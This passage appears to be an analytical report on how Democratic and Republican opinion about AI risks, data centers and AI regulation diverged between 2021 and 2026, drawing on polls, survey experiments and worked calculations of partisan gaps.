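Most of these figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on Tech Brew (2025), which put the gap that year at about 15 points.

Between 2023 and 2025, concern rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. These changes nearly canceled out, so Pew Research Center's national figure fell only from 52% to 50%.

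By September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov. Some of the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans may come from differences between YouGov's method and Pew's. Pew asked about feelings rather than the seriousness of risks, and it counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, which usually makes the parties look more alike. But the gap is probably too large for method alone to explain.

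Polls on data centers give a better idea of when the party gap opened, because Public First asked about them twice in 2026. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported that in January, 28% of adults opposed a new data center within three miles of their home, with similar results in both parties. By July, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were opposed, compared with 33% of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. A clear party gap on local data centers therefore opened within about six months, although opposing one isn't the same as fearing AI, since people also worry about electricity bills.

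In October, 81% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 58% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, as WOND Radio reported.

### Distrust of whoever governs

People may worry more about a dangerous technology when they distrust the government that is supposed to control it. Republicans were more concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president. The gap closed and then reversed after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

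Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) is the best evidence for this explanation. It compares the shares of Democrats and Republicans who have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
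| The US government | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| The US government | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| US companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| US companies | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

The companies can serve as a rough comparison, because voters didn't replace their leaders in 2024. If Democrats had only become more negative about AI in general, their distrust of the government and of companies should have grown by similar amounts relative to Republicans'. The shift between the parties is:

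shift = (Democrats − Republicans in 2026) − (Democrats − Republicans in 2024)

This gives a shift of 13 − (−16), or 29 points, for the government and 12 − (−1), or 13 points, for companies. The 16-point difference between the two probably reflects who was in power. The 13-point shift on companies could come from a more general change in opinion, or from Democrats associating the companies with Trump.

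Democrats still have faith in regulation. In a March 2025 Pew survey reported by Anderson and Bishop, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

These figures show a correlation between distrust and the party in power, but they don't prove that distrust makes people see a higher risk of extinction or inequality. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) note in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that a 2019 report by Zhang and Dafoe found Democrats more supportive than Republicans of developing AI. Democrats held this view even though Trump was president then too, but AI was hardly a political issue at the time, so few people would have connected it with him.

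### Signals from Trump and other leaders

Most people have limited time to study AI, so many may adopt the positions of politicians they trust or reject those of politicians they dislike. Political scientists call positions used this way party cues.

Trump has given supporters several reasons to see AI as a Republican cause. Before 2026, he signed an executive order telling officials to propose a national policy that would be "minimally burdensome" for AI companies. In September 2026 he called warnings about AI a "hoax", and later that month he appeared outside the White House with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other technology executives. He has also argued that data centers can enrich communities and help the country beat China in AI. But he showed some caution in early October, shortly before Ipsos began its interviews, when he announced an AI task force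 called the "Super Intelligence Force".

The "hoax" remark could not have started the change, which Pew had already measured in February. It could have widened the gap or made it last longer, but no poll isolates its effect.

Opinions of AI companies fit the idea that people follow political signals. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation ranking of well-known brands that Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's 2026 scores differed by only 1 point between the parties. Earlier in the year, the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

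The contrast is suggestive, but two companies are a very small sample. Some Democrats may have approved of Anthropic's refusal regardless of what Trump thought of it. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring Republicans. That is plausible, but the poll didn't test it.

### What experiments show

An experiment can separate the effect of a politician's name from other differences between Democrats and Republicans. The closest test is a January poll of 2,093 adults by Public First, which asked about data centers. Among Harris voters, 49% supported a plan to build more of them in the United States, but 28% did when the question described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers. Among people undecided about the midterm elections, support fell from 36% to 15%.

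The second question added both Trump's name and the purpose of developing AI, so the 21-point fall among Harris voters can't be credited to Trump alone. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told Plautz and Marshall that both probably carried political baggage, but that Trump's name seemed especially damaging among Democrats and undecided voters. A better experiment would randomly give each person one of four descriptions, with or without AI and with or without Trump. The effect of the name would then be:

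effect of Trump's name = support when the plan mentions AI and Trump − support when it mentions only AI

Comparing that effect among Democrats and Republicans would show how far the name drives them apart.

A much larger experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

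The statements also brought people's views closer together. Those who started out positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and vice versa. If real political debate has driven Americans apart, who is speaking may therefore matter more than what they argue. Battiston and colleagues didn't test that, since they avoided using real leaders.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) examined whether a candidate's position on AI changes how voters see the candidate. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, randomly varying the candidate's party and position. Trump voters strongly favored Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Nationally, they were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state regulation, as Trump does.

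This suggests that Republican voters don't simply copy Trump's views on AI. But protecting children is an unusually popular cause, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws.

There is still little experimental evidence. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial for the fall of 2026 in which 600 to 800 participants reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI. The trial could show whether group loyalties affect those answers, but it doesn't test whether signals from party leaders do.

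### Older disagreements

The parties differ about twice as much on inequality as on the other harms, probably because Democrats have long been much more likely than Republicans to see economic inequality as a serious problem and to want the government to reduce it. Who governs and what Trump says can't easily explain why the gap is larger on inequality.

The gap was 13 to 16 points on decision-making and extinction, and 30 points on inequality. If general attitudes to AI and to Trump account for 13 to 16 points on every harm, the subject of inequality itself accounts for the other 14 to 17. This estimate is rough, because those attitudes may not matter equally for each harm. A more direct test would be to ask half of a sample about the risk of rising inequality without mentioning AI.

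The word "risk" may add to the gap. A Republican who expects AI to make some people very rich might not see that as a harm, and so might not call it a high risk. This problem doesn't arise with human extinction, which everyone agrees would be bad.

Jacobson and colleagues describe how a new issue can become attached to older disputes. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early on, neither party had a settled position on AI, and supporters of a bill could present it in ways that avoided familiar arguments. Cooperation became harder as AI became more closely tied to issues on which the parties already had firm positions, and as lawmakers moved from general principles to stricter rules. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted responded, and voters' views may not change in the same way as politicians'.

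Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and found that people's beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to match their party preferences (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred policies that would help workers adapt. The survey captured opinions at one time, so it can't show whether party loyalty shaped these beliefs or the reverse.

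Democrats may also have more reason to worry about their own work. *The Politics of AI* (2026) found that they tend to have jobs more exposed to AI. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats used AI frequently at work, compared with 25% of Republicans, and differences in education accounted for most of that gap. So their unease doesn't come from lack of experience with AI. In the Axios Harris survey, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. But the parties' typical occupations change slowly, so exposure at work can't easily explain why Republicans were more worried than Democrats as recently as 2023.

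The change of government best explains when the reversal happened, and the older dispute over inequality explains why one gap is much wider than the others. Trump's signals probably contributed, but most of the evidence for that is correlational.

### Agreement on regulation

The parties differ less over what to do about AI than over how dangerous it is to society, at least when the question doesn't mention Trump. In the October poll, two-thirds of Americans said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, including 54% of Republicans. Another 22% said it was doing about the right amount.

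Two other polls asked about specific kinds of regulation. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers one by AIPI, and the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* covers one by the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | The federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 points |
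| AIPI, in Fort Worth Star-Telegram, 2026 | The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| UMass Amherst, in Cobb County Courier, 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 points |

The October gap may be larger because respondents were judging the current government, which Trump leads, while the other questions were about what a government should do. The UMass researchers also reported that party had no significant effect on support for regulation once they adjusted for age, education, ideology and other traits. But because most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, adjusting for ideology also removes much of the difference between the parties.

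A survey from early 2026 shows how much naming politicians can affect answers about AI. About two in three Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, with roughly equal shares among Democrats, independents and Republicans, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. But when pollsters asked in the same survey whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported. That 65-point gap was smaller than the 75- or 76-point gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy.

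Majorities of both parties also think AI is developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% of adults said so in the AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, the day before Ipsos began its interviews.

### Divisions among Republicans

Republicans are also divided over Trump's handling of AI. In the October poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement approved of it. Other Republicans split almost evenly, with 49% approving and 50% disapproving. Overall, 30% of adults approved, while 92% of Democrats and 75% of independents disapproved.

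About six in ten Republicans in the poll belonged to the MAGA group, which gives an approval rate for the whole party:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 49% = 68%

Among Republicans, 68% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 54% said the government was doing too little to regulate it, so at least 22% (68 + 54 − 100) held both views. Republicans' approval of Trump's handling of AI is therefore an unreliable guide to whether they want more regulation.

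Republican politicians disagree too. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri have argued that the rapid growth of AI could damage the party's appeal to ordinary workers, the Daily Herald reported. According to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), in May only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of AI, and about three in four wanted it to set rules or principles.

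Toscano and Stone asked voters about statements from both sides of this dispute without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man", while 35% agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that the country should cut red tape to help its AI companies win.

### Trust in the parties on AI

Democrats are more uneasy about AI, but the public doesn't clearly prefer their party to handle it. In October, 49% of adults trusted neither party on AI, the highest share for any of the 13 topics in the poll. The next highest was 41%, for reducing corruption in government. The April figures come from the topline by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026).

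| Trusted more to handle AI | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 19% | 26% |
| Republicans | 18% | 19% |
| Both equally | 11% | 6% |
| Neither | 51% | 49% |

Ipsos asked half the sample this question each time. The Democrats' 7-point gain is about twice the margin of error for the change, but the small fall in "neither" could easily be due to chance. In March, an NBC News poll of registered voters had also found the parties nearly tied. According to The Washington Times (2026), 20% thought Republicans were better on AI, 19% chose Democrats, 33% said neither was good and 24% saw little difference.

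The Democrats' gain on AI probably had little to do with AI itself. Their lead over Republicans in trust on the issue grew by 6 points between April and October, from 1 to 7. As the midterms approached, their position relative to Republicans also improved on the other ten topics that Ipsos asked about in both polls, including taxes and crime. Those gains ranged from 6 to 13 points, so AI was among the topics on which Democrats gained least.
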